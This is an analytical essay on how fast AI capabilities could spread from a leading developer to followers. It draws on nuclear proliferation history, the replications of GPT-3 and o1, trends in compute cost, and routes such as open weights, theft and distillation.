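The physicists decided on a plutonium bomb. They could have finished a uranium design much sooner, but they thought plutonium had more potential and was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that the government of a real country might have preferred quick results. The physicists finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. It was detailed enough for a machine shop to make the device. A veteran Livermore designer told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

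By the 1960s, secrecy about the basic design was a weak barrier. The experiment is much weaker evidence of whether a small country could have built a bomb. The physicists were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in the subject. They knew that a bomb was possible, had twenty years of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors to draw on, and didn't have to make any plutonium. The laboratory estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff, which is far more than the cost of the three person-years of design work.

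### Skill that nobody can write down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as a design and plutonium. Their chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) starts with the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do, hardly anyone can explain, and nobody teaches a child with a list of instructions. They looked for the same kind of knowledge in the wartime work at Los Alamos, in interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, and in the history of later bomb programmes.

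Mackenzie and Spinardi found that physicists had badly underestimated the work needed to make an atomic bomb. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), recounts that the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people.

Their best-known example is the Soviet bomb. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it. They had some of Europe's best physicists, and Stalin gave the work top priority, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though several British scientists had worked on it.

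Much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so not all of the four years can count as time spent relearning skills. The early history of Livermore comes closer to isolating the effect of lacking hands-on skills. Dennis points out that its designers had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos when the laboratory opened in 1952, and their first two tests still failed. One explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. But the designers were trying new materials and techniques, which was harder than copying an existing design. Dennis also cites press reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. If the reports are right, this help did little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb.

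None of these cases is clear-cut, and Dennis concludes only that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably not fail altogether. Mackenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

The need for tacit knowledge can also shrink over time. When laboratories first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later they could buy a machine that did it.

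### Why there aren't twenty nuclear powers

In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

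More countries could build a nuclear bomb than the nine that have one. Germany and Japan have the scientists and the industry, but both rely on American protection and have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build one. Sweden worked towards a bomb and then gave up the effort. At least four obstacles kept the number down, and not all of them have a counterpart in AI.

Compute is AI's closest counterpart to fissile material. Making either takes huge, expensive plants, and a clever design can reduce the amount a builder needs but not eliminate it. But compute is much easier to get. Manufacturers sell advanced chips in large numbers to ordinary businesses, although governments restrict some sales, and a builder can rent chips instead of buying them. A state also needs fresh plutonium for every bomb, whereas anyone who has trained a model can copy its weights for free and needs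 only enough chips to run the copies.

AI has no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and one would be hard to enforce. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers for RAND by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Inspectors can see nuclear plants, which have a narrow range of uses. Military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI systems recognisably different from civilian ones, but this would not stop anyone from building an AGI.

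Alliances might give countries less reason to build their own AGI, as they did with nuclear weapons. The United States promises to use its own nuclear weapons to protect Japan in an emergency, so Japan doesn't need to own any. An ally could share an AGI in a similar way. But Japan's companies and ministries would want to use it every day, and depending on a foreign supplier for that is a bigger commitment than depending on an ally for protection in an emergency.

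Of the obstacles to the spread of nuclear weapons, the choice not to build them applies least to AGI. A nuclear arsenal earns nothing and is expensive to maintain, so a government that feels safe has good reason not to have one. An AGI could pay for itself. Few governments or large companies would refuse to have one on principle, though many might decide that renting is cheaper than building.

The nuclear record therefore gives some support to both sides. It shows that a hard-to-make material can hold back countries that understand the science. But treaties, alliances and countries' own choices probably explain much of why nine countries have nuclear weapons, rather than the twenty Kennedy warned of. These would do less to hold back AGI, so it should spread further among those who can get the compute.

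### Repeating GPT-3

Language models provide a more direct test. In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The paper explained the general design and showed how much a model gained from size alone, but OpenAI didn't release the weights or the training software. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traces what other developers did next.

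DeepMind had a better model, called Gopher, after seven months. Meta was the first developer to say it was trying to replicate GPT-3 and then publish a success. Its model, OPT-175B, came out after 23 months. Cottier counted a model as a replication if its developers trained it from scratch with the same architecture and it scored within 2% of the original on the same tests. He has since said he would probably not count OPT-175B if he were starting again, in which case 23 months is too short. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, also tried to replicate GPT-3, with free compute from a cloud company, and got as far as a model with 20 billion weights.

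Cottier judged that compute was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, and that expertise came second. He estimated that a typical project would spend 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, and 31 times as much as on collecting the raw text. Most of the necessary ideas were public, and builders could make up for some lack of skill with money. On a compute budget of about $2 million, only the three to seven best laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because others would have wasted too much of the money. With about $10 million, about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience with fairly large models could have done it, because they could have afforded some failed attempts.

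DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the chips, engineers and data. They lacked the insight that such models were so useful and improved so predictably with size, and they got it from OpenAI's papers and the publicity around GPT-3. Cottier guesses that without the papers, another developer would have needed about six months to discover the same thing, though he allows for anything from one month to eighteen. Premise 2 was correct for these two companies, because they were able to build such models once they learned the principle.

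It was wrong for most others. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or government laboratory had built a comparable model on its own in the two years after GPT-3. Every builder he knew of was a company with more than $10 million that worked on machine learning, or a partnership that included one. For example, the French state paid for about €3 million of compute for the model BLOOM, but an AI company, Hugging Face, led its development.

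Lack of money can't have stopped governments, since almost all of them could easily afford $10 million. Some hadn't recognized GPT-3's significance or didn't care, and those that did care found it easier to pay an existing team than to assemble one. Cottier's survey also covers only public projects, so an intelligence agency could have trained a model without appearing in it.

Published tools reduced the need for skill, much as the PCR machine had done. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, gives the example of Megatron-LM, free software from Nvidia that divides the training of a large model among many chips. Meta used it for OPT-175B, and EleutherAI used it too. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2, the much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, said that with this code and enough money, "a high school student could do it". Cottier makes a similar claim about replicating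 GPT-3 with a later version of the code, but still ranks expertise as the second-biggest obstacle.

He also estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code beforehand, EleutherAI would have finished its 20-billion-parameter model about two months sooner and Meta would have saved about two weeks. A team with enough experienced engineers can work out most of what the leader doesn't publish. The secrecy delayed even EleutherAI, the weaker team, less than its shortage of compute did.

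### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of the reasoning models mentioned in the last section. OpenAI said that o1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which means having a model practise on tasks, and showed that it did better with more practice and more time to think. OpenAI didn't publish its method, and it hid the model's full chain of reasoning from users. Just over four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and published both its method and the model's weights.

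DeepSeek took four months and Meta took 23, but DeepSeek had less to do. Meta trained a model from scratch, while DeepSeek built R1 from a strong language model it had just trained, so it already had the chips, the staff and most of the code. It was in much the same position as DeepMind in 2020. It learned from the announcement which direction was worth trying and could do the rest itself, perhaps with some help from distillation, as OpenAI alleged. A bank without those resources could not have read the same announcement in September 2024 and built a model like R1 by January.

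The four months are also counted only from OpenAI's public announcement. OpenAI must have had the method working for some time before that, and if it had announced nothing, DeepSeek would have had no reason to start.

### What stays scarce

Once the design principles are known, compute is the scarcest input, followed by people who have already trained large models. For GPT-3, data cost little by comparison. A lack of engineering details and tacit knowledge delayed capable teams by weeks or months. The delay may have been years for the nuclear bomb, but its builders couldn't download each other's tools as AI developers can.

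Cottier's ranking is based on models from 2020 to 2022, and some of it may have changed since. Unpublished details are evidently still useful, since Anthropic cut material from METR's report for fear of helping other developers. Expertise may be getting easier to obtain. OpenAI's agents already complete most jobs that involve monitoring a training run, and a follower that can rent such agents needs fewer experienced staff. Unlike bombs, AI systems can help design their successors. Agents can also help a follower use its chips more efficiently, but it would still need a data centre.

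Premise 2 therefore holds for a fairly small group. It includes companies that already train large models on their own or rented clusters, and governments rich and determined enough to hire such a company or build a rival. Tomasik's narrower version, about wealthy and sophisticated groups not too far behind the leaders, describes them well. The drug companies and car makers in the opening scenario are mostly outside the group, even if they follow the research closely. So are most governments, if building an AGI costs anything like Levin and Maas's figure of $80 billion a year for a sprint, which is about what India spends on its armed forces. A country that waits may pay far less, depending on how quickly the cost of training a given model falls.

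## How falling costs help followers catch up

In 2017, training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. If the cost of training an AGI fell as fast, a bank that had no hope of building the first one might be able to afford its own a few years later. Most followers lack compute above all. Premise 3, that they build an AGI soon after the first one appears, therefore depends heavily on how quickly training gets cheaper, though cheaper training also helps the leader.

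### One improvement, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use the ImageNet figures to introduce a simple model of who can build what. A developer spends an amount *i* on training. The price of hardware determines how much compute *b* the money buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms determines what performance *p* the compute yields:

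*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) and *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a model predicts text. Both functions rise over time, so next year the same money will buy more compute, and the same compute will produce a better model.

The access effect is that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys more performance. These are two descriptions of the same improvement.

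Suppose three developers have budgets that never change: a large company that spends heavily to advance the field, a smaller company, and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some capability X. As training becomes more efficient, the large company's budget becomes enough to do it, then the smaller company's, and eventually the individual's. But by then the large company can train a far more capable model on the same budget. Followers can therefore all reach the leader's earlier capabilities while the leader stays ahead.

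The model assumes that budgets stay fixed, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that developers use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop all three assumptions. Followers do better if they can use other people's models, but worse if leaders raise their spending or keep their discoveries to themselves.

### How fast costs are falling

Hardware is the easier half to measure. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The gains come in spurts. Performance per dollar hardly improved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. After adjusting for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but does about 200 times as much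 work.

Software efficiency means getting the same ability from less training compute, through better algorithms or better data. Researchers usually estimate it by choosing a level of ability and looking for models that reached it with less and less compute. Developers often keep their compute figures secret, so researchers have few models to compare and can get absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved at that rate for a year, it would increase by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

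The more moderate estimates still differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the improvement at two to six times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures of between three and four times. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measures the cost of running models rather than training them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly and finds a median of about ten times a year, with a range from 2 to 400. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60 times.

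Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this evidence, calls it "pretty shoddy", and gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. One of its comparisons is between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025 and trained with about as much compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, which implies a rate of two to five times a year.

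Multiplying the best guess for software progress by the hardware trend gives a fifteenfold fall in cost each year. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $67 million in a year and $4.4 million in two. If software improves only twofold a year, the same run would cost $110 million in two years.

Meanwhile the leaders spend more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the cost of training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, grows 3.5-fold a year. Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data suggests slower growth. The most expensive known run in July 2026 cost about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, or roughly a doubling each year. Total spending on compute, which also covers experiments and serving customers, has grown faster at some companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic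 spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Forecasters often multiply these trends into one figure for effective compute, which is compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth a year for the largest training runs. A follower whose budget doesn't grow still gets the gains from hardware and algorithms, but not the gain from investment.

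### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a frontier training run costs $1 billion today. A follower can spend $20 million a year, one fiftieth as much, all of it on one run. Combined hardware and software efficiency improves fourfold a year for both, and the leader triples its spending every year.

The follower reaches today's frontier when four multiplied by itself *t* times makes up for the factor of 50:

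4ᵗ = 50, so *t* = ln 50 / ln 4 ≈ 2.8 years

The leader's effective compute has been growing by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 a year, so the follower is now ln 50 / ln 12 ≈ 1.6 years behind. When the follower reaches today's frontier, the lag will have grown to 2.8 years.

| | Today | In 2.8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's spending on a run | $1 billion | $22 billion |
| Follower's spending on a run | $20 million | $20 million |
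| Leader's effective compute (today's frontier = 1) | 1 | 1,100 |
| Follower's effective compute | 0.02 | 1 |
| Follower's calendar lag | 1.6 years | 2.8 years |

People who ask how far behind a follower is may want either number. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls them the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level) and the forward-looking gap (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level). Published figures are usually backward-looking because calculating them requires no forecast. In the example, anyone who used the backward-looking gap as a forecast would expect the follower to reach the leader's current level more than a year too early.

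The follower in the example moves along the leader's path at ln 4 / ln 12, or 56%, of the leader's speed. It eventually reaches every level the leader reaches, but its lag grows by a little over five months each year.

The lag stops growing if both budgets grow at the same rate. Suppose efficiency multiplies by *e* and each budget by *s* every year. The leader always has 50 times the follower's effective compute, and it always took the leader the same time to multiply its own by 50:

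lag = ln 50 / ln(*e* × *s*)

The formula does not depend on the date, so the lag stays constant over time. It is 1.6 years if both budgets triple each year and 2.8 years if neither budget grows. The leader has 50 times as much effective compute in both cases. A lag of 1.6 years can therefore reflect the same capability gap as a lag of 2.8 years, and a lag can shorten only because the whole field is moving faster.

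A smaller budget adds relatively little delay, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the gap. A follower with $2 million a year instead of $20 million would reach today's frontier only 1.7 years later. How fast efficiency improves matters much more. At the fifteenfold rate, the $20 million follower needs about 1.4 years, and over Epoch AI's 80% range for software the wait runs from eleven months to 3.6 years. Saving also helps, because money buys more later. At the original fourfold rate, a follower that saved its budget each year could afford today's frontier after about 2.2 years.

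Falling costs make the opening scenario, in which banks and car makers have an AGI four years after the first one, more plausible than the initial cost would suggest. Levin and Maas thought a sprint to AGI might cost $80 billion a year. If a single training run cost that much and the cost fell fourfold each year, the same run would cost about $310 million after four years, which many large companies could pay.

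The example leaves out the months a new run takes and the experiments needed to decide what to run, which take up most of the money. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, have far less compute than the American leaders but still use much more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A follower can skip some of the leader's failed experiments, but evidently not all of them.

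The leader can't keep tripling its spending every year for long. After six years its training run would cost about $730 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, all companies together already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI data centres and equipment, and most of that compute does not go to frontier developers. Once the leader's spending grows no faster than the follower's, the ratio between them stops growing, but it shrinks only if the follower's spending grows faster.

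### Who gets the savings

Leaders may gain efficiency faster than everyone else. Pilz and colleagues argue that this is because large developers hire many of the best researchers, who tend to find improvements first, and because they publish less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in detail in 2019, but released almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. Some large companies also design their own chips. Based on Epoch AI's price estimates and the chips' specifications on paper, Google got about two and a half times as much performance per dollar from its own TPU v6e at the end of 2025 as Nvidia's customers got from a GB300.

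A less obvious reason is that some algorithms save more compute at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model, separately and together, and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Together, the improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding those measured by other researchers brought the total to less than a hundredfold, which left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

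They found much of it by comparing designs at different scales. An LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, and the difference kept growing. They extrapolate that 88% of the gains they could account for (measured in logarithms) came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. They conclude that builders with a lot of compute have benefited more from progress in algorithms than small ones have.

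This is bad news for a follower on a fixed budget, because only developers who keep scaling up get the full reported efficiency gain. If the follower in the example gained threefold a year instead of fourfold, it would need about three and a half years rather than 2.8 to reach today's frontier. The experiments used tiny models, though, and applying the result to large ones requires extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Better data may also explain a large part of recent progress, and nobody knows whether its benefits depend on scale in the same way.

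Followers can save in a way the leader can't, through distillation, which means training on the answers of the leader's model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. The paper doubts that they innovate faster, and points out that leaders can copy them too, so gains that both sides share leave the gap at tenfold. Distillation is the exception, and the paper's weak guess is that it narrows the gap several times over without closing it. In the example, a single fivefold saving would cut the wait from 2.8 years to 1.7. Distillation probably helps explain why the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, by Epoch AI's measure.

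### Meek models

So far the follower with a fixed budget has only fallen further behind. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), three researchers at MIT, argue that it still catches up in the way that matters, which is how well its models perform. Their argument depends on diminishing returns to compute. A thousand times as much compute might not make a model noticeably better if the cheaper one is already good enough.

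They measure performance by loss, a model's average error in predicting text, for which lower is better. Researchers have found that loss falls with effective compute *C* roughly as follows:

*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no model can remove, because even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word. Each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about 30% of the remaining error, so each removes less than the one before, and later ones remove very little.

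Suppose two developers each spend $1,000 on training. Hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 and algorithms by 2.8 every year for both of them. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year, while the "meek" developer never spends more than $1,000. The difference in loss grows at first, peaks after a little over three years, and then shrinks, even though the difference in compute keeps growing faster. After ten years the leader is spending about $340 million on a run, and by the formula its advantage in loss is less than half what it was at the peak. The leader has removed nearly all the error it could, and the meek developer is approaching the same limit more slowly.

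How soon the gap in loss peaks depends on the formula used to estimate how loss falls with compute. With an older formula, it takes about ten years. Loss also doesn't directly measure how useful a model is, so Gundlach and colleagues convert it into scores on MMLU. The two models score about the same at first, then the leader goes far ahead, and later the scores converge. The leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several answers to all be correct.

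Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost about the same to use, the best ones have been quickly catching up with the best models overall. When they compare models by size instead, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looks constant or even growing.

They also raise doubts about the argument themselves. It depends on every model learning to predict the same body of human writing, so that they all approach the same limit. Recent models learn a great deal by practising on tasks or from text written by other models, so that limit may not apply to them. A tiny difference in loss can also hide a large difference in ability. Arithmetic makes up very little of what people write, so a model that can't add has only a slightly higher average loss. And even a small advantage in skill may be enough to win a contest almost every time.

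### When the gap closes

These doubts led to a revision. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from the original paper, drops the general claim that meek models catch up. It argues that whether they do depends on how one measures ability.

They compare two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. A bounded measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a test. If a bounded measure never falls as compute increases, the gap between the developers' scores eventually closes, because both approach the same highest score and the leader cannot exceed it.

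If a measure has no maximum, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given a mild condition on how smoothly it grows). In the worked example, the leader's effective compute multiplies by 12 each year and the follower's by 4. Their logarithms rise by about 2.5 and 1.4 a year, so the difference between the logarithms keeps growing, but their ratio settles at about 1.8. Taking logarithms again turns that ratio into a difference of about 0.6. A measure that grows like log log of compute therefore leaves a constant gap.

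Hardly anything people care about grows as slowly as the log of the log of compute. A developer has to square its compute to go up one step on that scale. If the first step takes it from 10²⁵ operations to 10⁵⁰, the next takes it to 10¹⁰⁰. In practice, then, the leader keeps its advantage on nearly every measure that has no maximum.

METR's tests of AI agents can produce either result from the same data. One measure is the share of tasks of a fixed length, such as one hour of human work, that an agent completes, which can't exceed 100%. The other is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, which has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the leader's task length doubles every seven months, and that a follower whose spending stays fixed moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. The table shows what these assumptions imply for two developers who start at GPT-4's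 level. The figures are illustrative, not a forecast.

| Years after the start | Leader's task length | Follower's task length | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

After ten years, a customer who only has one-hour jobs could use either the leader's or the follower's model and barely notice the difference. But a customer who wants to hand over a whole project would get about seven years of a person's work from the leader's agent and less than two weeks from the follower's.

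Accuracy can behave like a measure without a maximum. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to a test score, but it means a tenth as many mistakes, and an airline or a power company might care about each additional nine. Under the usual scaling formula, halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. The number of nines grows with the logarithm of compute, faster than log log, so a leader that keeps increasing its spending faster than its followers stays ahead by this measure indefinitely.

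A gap that eventually closes may still stay open for years. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls, which limit the compute a rival country can buy, merely delay the rival if ability has a ceiling, but can keep it behind for as long as the controls last if there is no ceiling.

### Which kind of measure AGI is

Both kinds of measure can apply to the same ability, as in chess. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat people doesn't need a bigger computer, though someone who wants to beat other chess programs may still need one.

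AGI is defined by a threshold, like beating people at chess, and an AI qualifies once it matches people. This is the right kind of measure for premise 3. Once one developer has shown that a certain amount of effective compute is enough, a follower with the necessary skills only has to wait until it can afford that amount. At the rates above, a follower with a fiftieth of the leader's budget would wait roughly one to four years, and perhaps less if it can learn from the leader's model. A government that spends a tenth as much as the leader would wait a little over half as long.

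Premise 5, that the owners of AGIs have comparable power, is about how their AIs compare with one another. When the follower in the worked example reaches the leader's old position, the leader has about 1,100 times as much effective compute as the follower. Both may have an AGI as defined, but this doesn't show that they are evenly matched.

Whether the difference matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that a program that recognises a fixed list of spoken commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words, and that software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Leaders lose their advantage in tasks like these, though they may keep their customers if switching is inconvenient. But in stock trading or a lawsuit, people are paid for doing better than an opponent, and a small advantage can bring most of the reward. Fogelson and colleagues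 acknowledge that their theorems don't cover such contests. If a government contract always goes to the best model, the leader wins it even when the gap is almost zero.

Sales data provide some evidence of this difference. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models unusually easily. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, even though the model hadn't changed, and newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of what it lost. The pace varied a lot by use. A frontier model's share of the work halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but didn't decline at all in translation. A plausible explanation is that models already translate nearly as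 well as they can, so customers stay with one that does it well, whereas programmers can still use every improvement. Companies that have built a model into their systems probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

Much of the work an AGI would do for a company resembles translation, in that extra ability stops helping once the work is done correctly. An insurer whose AI already processes claims correctly doesn't need a better AI than its competitor's. Scientific research, military planning and the design of better AI are more like programming, because nobody has found a level of ability at them beyond which more would be useless. In military planning and AI design, the owner is also usually trying to stay ahead of a rival.

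People who expect a takeoff of any kind have reason to think AI can become much more useful than a capable person, because otherwise there would be no takeoff. The leader's AI may then already be far beyond a capable person's level when followers build their first AGI. If AI could not improve that much, followers would soon have AGIs about as good as the leader's.

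## How AI capabilities spread and what slows them

A follower that waits for training to get cheaper still has to learn what to train, though it may not need to train anything if it can get a finished model. Premise 3, that followers have an AGI soon after the leader does, therefore also depends on how methods and models spread. The table lists the main routes.

| Route | What the follower gains | Typical speed | Can the leader reverse it? | What slows it |
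|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | The method, or part of it | Months, including a new training run | No | Leaders publish less |
| Staff who change employer | The method and practical skill | Months | No, but the knowledge goes out of date | Higher pay at leading companies |
| Rediscovery after news of a success | A method that does the same job | Months | No | Leaders announce less |
| Open-weight release | A copy | Hours or days | No | Owners keep their best weights private |
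| Theft | A copy, or the method | Hard to predict | No | Security |
| Rented access | Use only | Minutes | Yes | Identity checks, regional bans, unreleased models |
| Distillation | Some of the model's skills | Weeks or months | No, but it can cut off further answers | Blocked accounts, hidden reasoning |

Export controls on chips can slow every route except renting a model from its owner, because a follower needs chips both to train a model and to run a copy.

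### Learning the method

A published method becomes available to everyone at once, including the leaders, and can't be withdrawn once competitors have read it. DeepSeek has published techniques such as GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less computation, and Epoch AI points out that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature. But even a follower that completely understood a new model on the day it came out might need three months for its own training run, while the leader kept working.

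When leading developers publish less, followers have to work out the methods themselves, but they do this faster once they know a result is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister ran the first one in 1954. DeepMind released little information about AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein shapes, yet a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Several developers did the same with reasoning models after OpenAI announced o1, sometimes with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1. Its estimate for o1 is ten times higher but is largely guesswork.

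A leader can prevent this kind of rediscovery only by keeping its success secret, which is difficult for a company that makes its money by selling models.

Researchers who change employers bring methods with them, along with the practical skill that papers leave out. Some have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI. But researchers also move towards the leading companies, which pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist typically earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also guesses that pay is part of why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A government laboratory on civil-service salaries would probably find recruitment even harder.

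### Getting a copy

If the developer of the first AGI published its weights, everyone with enough chips could have an AGI within days, but they wouldn't necessarily be able to build one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that open-weight releases often leave out the training data or the full code. Recipients of such a release can run the model and retrain it for other purposes, but can't reproduce it from scratch.

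Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer monitor how they use the model or tighten its filters. A licence is a poor substitute for that control. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but according to Özcan and colleagues, people in China allegedly used its models for military purposes.

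Followers who rely on open weights therefore depend on other companies' business plans, which change. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after the success of R1. By April 2026, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving toward closed models, and Meta was reportedly planning to keep the weights of its next model private, at least at first.

A follower can also steal a model's weights, which is the only way to get a copy if the owner has neither released nor sold the model. The owner can fix the weakness that let the thief in, but it can't get the copy back. Stolen research code and notes might be more useful than weights to a follower that wants to build the next version and has people who can use them.

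Companies can make model weights harder to steal by limiting who can access them and watching for unusual activity. RAND found that companies may still need government help against determined states. This suggests that theft is an option mainly for countries with strong intelligence services, and that a car maker, for example, is unlikely to get an AGI this way.

### Renting a model and learning from it

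Renting is the quickest way to use a strong model, and the only kind of access the owner can fully revoke. Some owners limit access from the start. Zhang reports, for example, that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because of what it might do in cyberattacks.

Some customers rent a model mainly for distillation. They send the stronger model a large set of questions, discard the bad answers and train their own model to predict the rest word by word. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers warned that relying too much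 on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

In an experiment reported in *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained versions of a small Meta model, with three billion weights, on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. This raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and bare answers raised it to only 3.4%. On MATH, a harder test, bare answers raised the score from 1% to 11% and worked solutions raised it to between 12% and 16%, so the model still failed most of the problems.

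These results help explain why companies hide their models' reasoning. Some show customers a summary instead, which is less useful for training a competitor's model but still helps.

A student model also learns less when it is much smaller than its teacher. R1 scores 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Of the Qwen models trained on R1's output, one with 32 billion weights scores 73% and one with 1.5 billion scores 29%, according to Epoch AI.

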